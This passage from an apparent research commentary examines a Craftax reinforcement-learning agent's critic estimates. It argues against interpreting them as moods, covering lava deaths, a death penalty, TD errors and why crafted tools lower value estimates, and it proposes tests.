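Lava is the better option only in the first row. Naderi and colleagues tested the change in the last row by training a second agent for 10 billion steps with a penalty of 2 for death, including death in lava. They report that this agent no longer ended its episodes in lava.

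The penalty result is hard to explain as depression. For an agent with nothing left to collect, a penalty for dying can only lower the value of its situation. By Naderi and colleagues' definition, an accurate critic would rate such states at least as depressed as before. Yet the agent stays alive, because the penalty makes entering the lava worse relative to continuing.

The mood reading is even stranger for an injured agent. Suppose an agent has earned everything, has plenty of food and water, and is down to 5 health points. If it regains one point every 10 steps, the next four points are worth about 0.31 in total. Its value is higher than that of the same agent at full health, so the definition would make the wounded agent happier.

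The estimates do affect training. Entering lava gives no reward and ends the episode, so the TD error for that step is 0 minus the current estimate. If the estimate is negative, the error is positive and training makes the step more likely. In the 28% of cases where the estimate was zero or higher, training didn't encourage the step, and some of these may have been accidents.

The margins in this example are only thousandths or hundredths, so a critic that estimates 0.01 too low could give a negative estimate when the true value is positive. The share of negative estimates is therefore weak evidence without a comparison with real returns. Naderi and colleagues also don't report how common negative estimates and low supplies are late in episodes that don't end in lava, which would show whether these features are specific to lava deaths.

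A critic with separate outputs for achievements and health would show how much each contributes to a negative estimate. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tried something similar in Crafter, with a separate critic for each category of achievement. However, each critic learned its own policy, so their estimates don't necessarily add up to the value of the policy the agent actually follows.

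Naderi and colleagues also report that the agent with the penalty collected diamonds and ate plants much more often. Surviving longer gives more time for both, but the learning rate may also have contributed. The penalty agent's learning rate fell to zero over its 10 billion training steps, while the other agent's checkpoint came a tenth of the way through a longer schedule. In the harder, full version of Craftax, Matthews and colleagues saw rewards rise faster near the end of training, in runs of both 1 billion and 10 billion steps, and suspected that the learning-rate schedule was the cause.

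### Why tools lower the estimate

The inventory test is the clearest evidence against reading this critic's estimates as preferences. Late inventories, which usually hold more and better tools, lowered the estimate in both observations in 89.1% of episodes. In an example that starts with an empty inventory, adding wood, a wood pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe in turn also generally lowered it. Yet the agent made an iron pickaxe in 96.6% of the training episodes logged at the checkpoint, so the lower estimates don't mean that it preferred an empty inventory.

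The value drops because the agent has already collected the reward. Suppose the agent can craft a tool now for a reward of 1, and the state after crafting has a value of 5. With a discount of 0.99, the current state is worth 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. Crafting lowers the value by 0.95, but it is still the right choice, because waiting a step and then crafting is worth only 0.99 × 5.95, or about 5.89. An agent that avoided the drop would never collect the reward.

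The critic's input doesn't list the remaining rewards, so the critic needs the inventory to estimate how many are left. A stone pickaxe shows that the agent has already collected wood, placed a table, made a wood pickaxe, collected stone and made the stone pickaxe, so at most 17 of the 22 achievements remain. An iron pickaxe also requires a furnace, coal and iron, so an agent that has one has unlocked at least nine achievements.

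Tools can also make new rewards possible. An iron pickaxe usually signals a late stage of the game, but it raises the estimate when a diamond is in front of the agent, because the agent can use it to earn one more achievement.

If someone took away the agent's tools late in a real game, its achievements would still count as earned, and making the tools again would earn no reward. The agent's future reward would stay about the same or fall, while the critic's estimate would usually rise. So the swap doesn't show that losing tools would be good for the agent. In ordinary play the estimate can still be a good forecast, because an agent with an empty inventory normally has most of its achievements ahead of it. The edit breaks that connection by removing the tools while the achievements stay earned.

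An experimenter could test this directly by removing the tools from the game itself, running the frozen policy many times and comparing the average return with the estimate. This is possible because Matthews and colleagues made the whole game state available as a single object.

Another test would retrain the critic with an added input that lists which of the 22 achievements have already been earned, so that it no longer needs to infer them from the inventory. If tools lower the estimate only because they indicate rewards already collected, then adding a pickaxe while keeping the list fixed should leave the estimate about the same or raise it.
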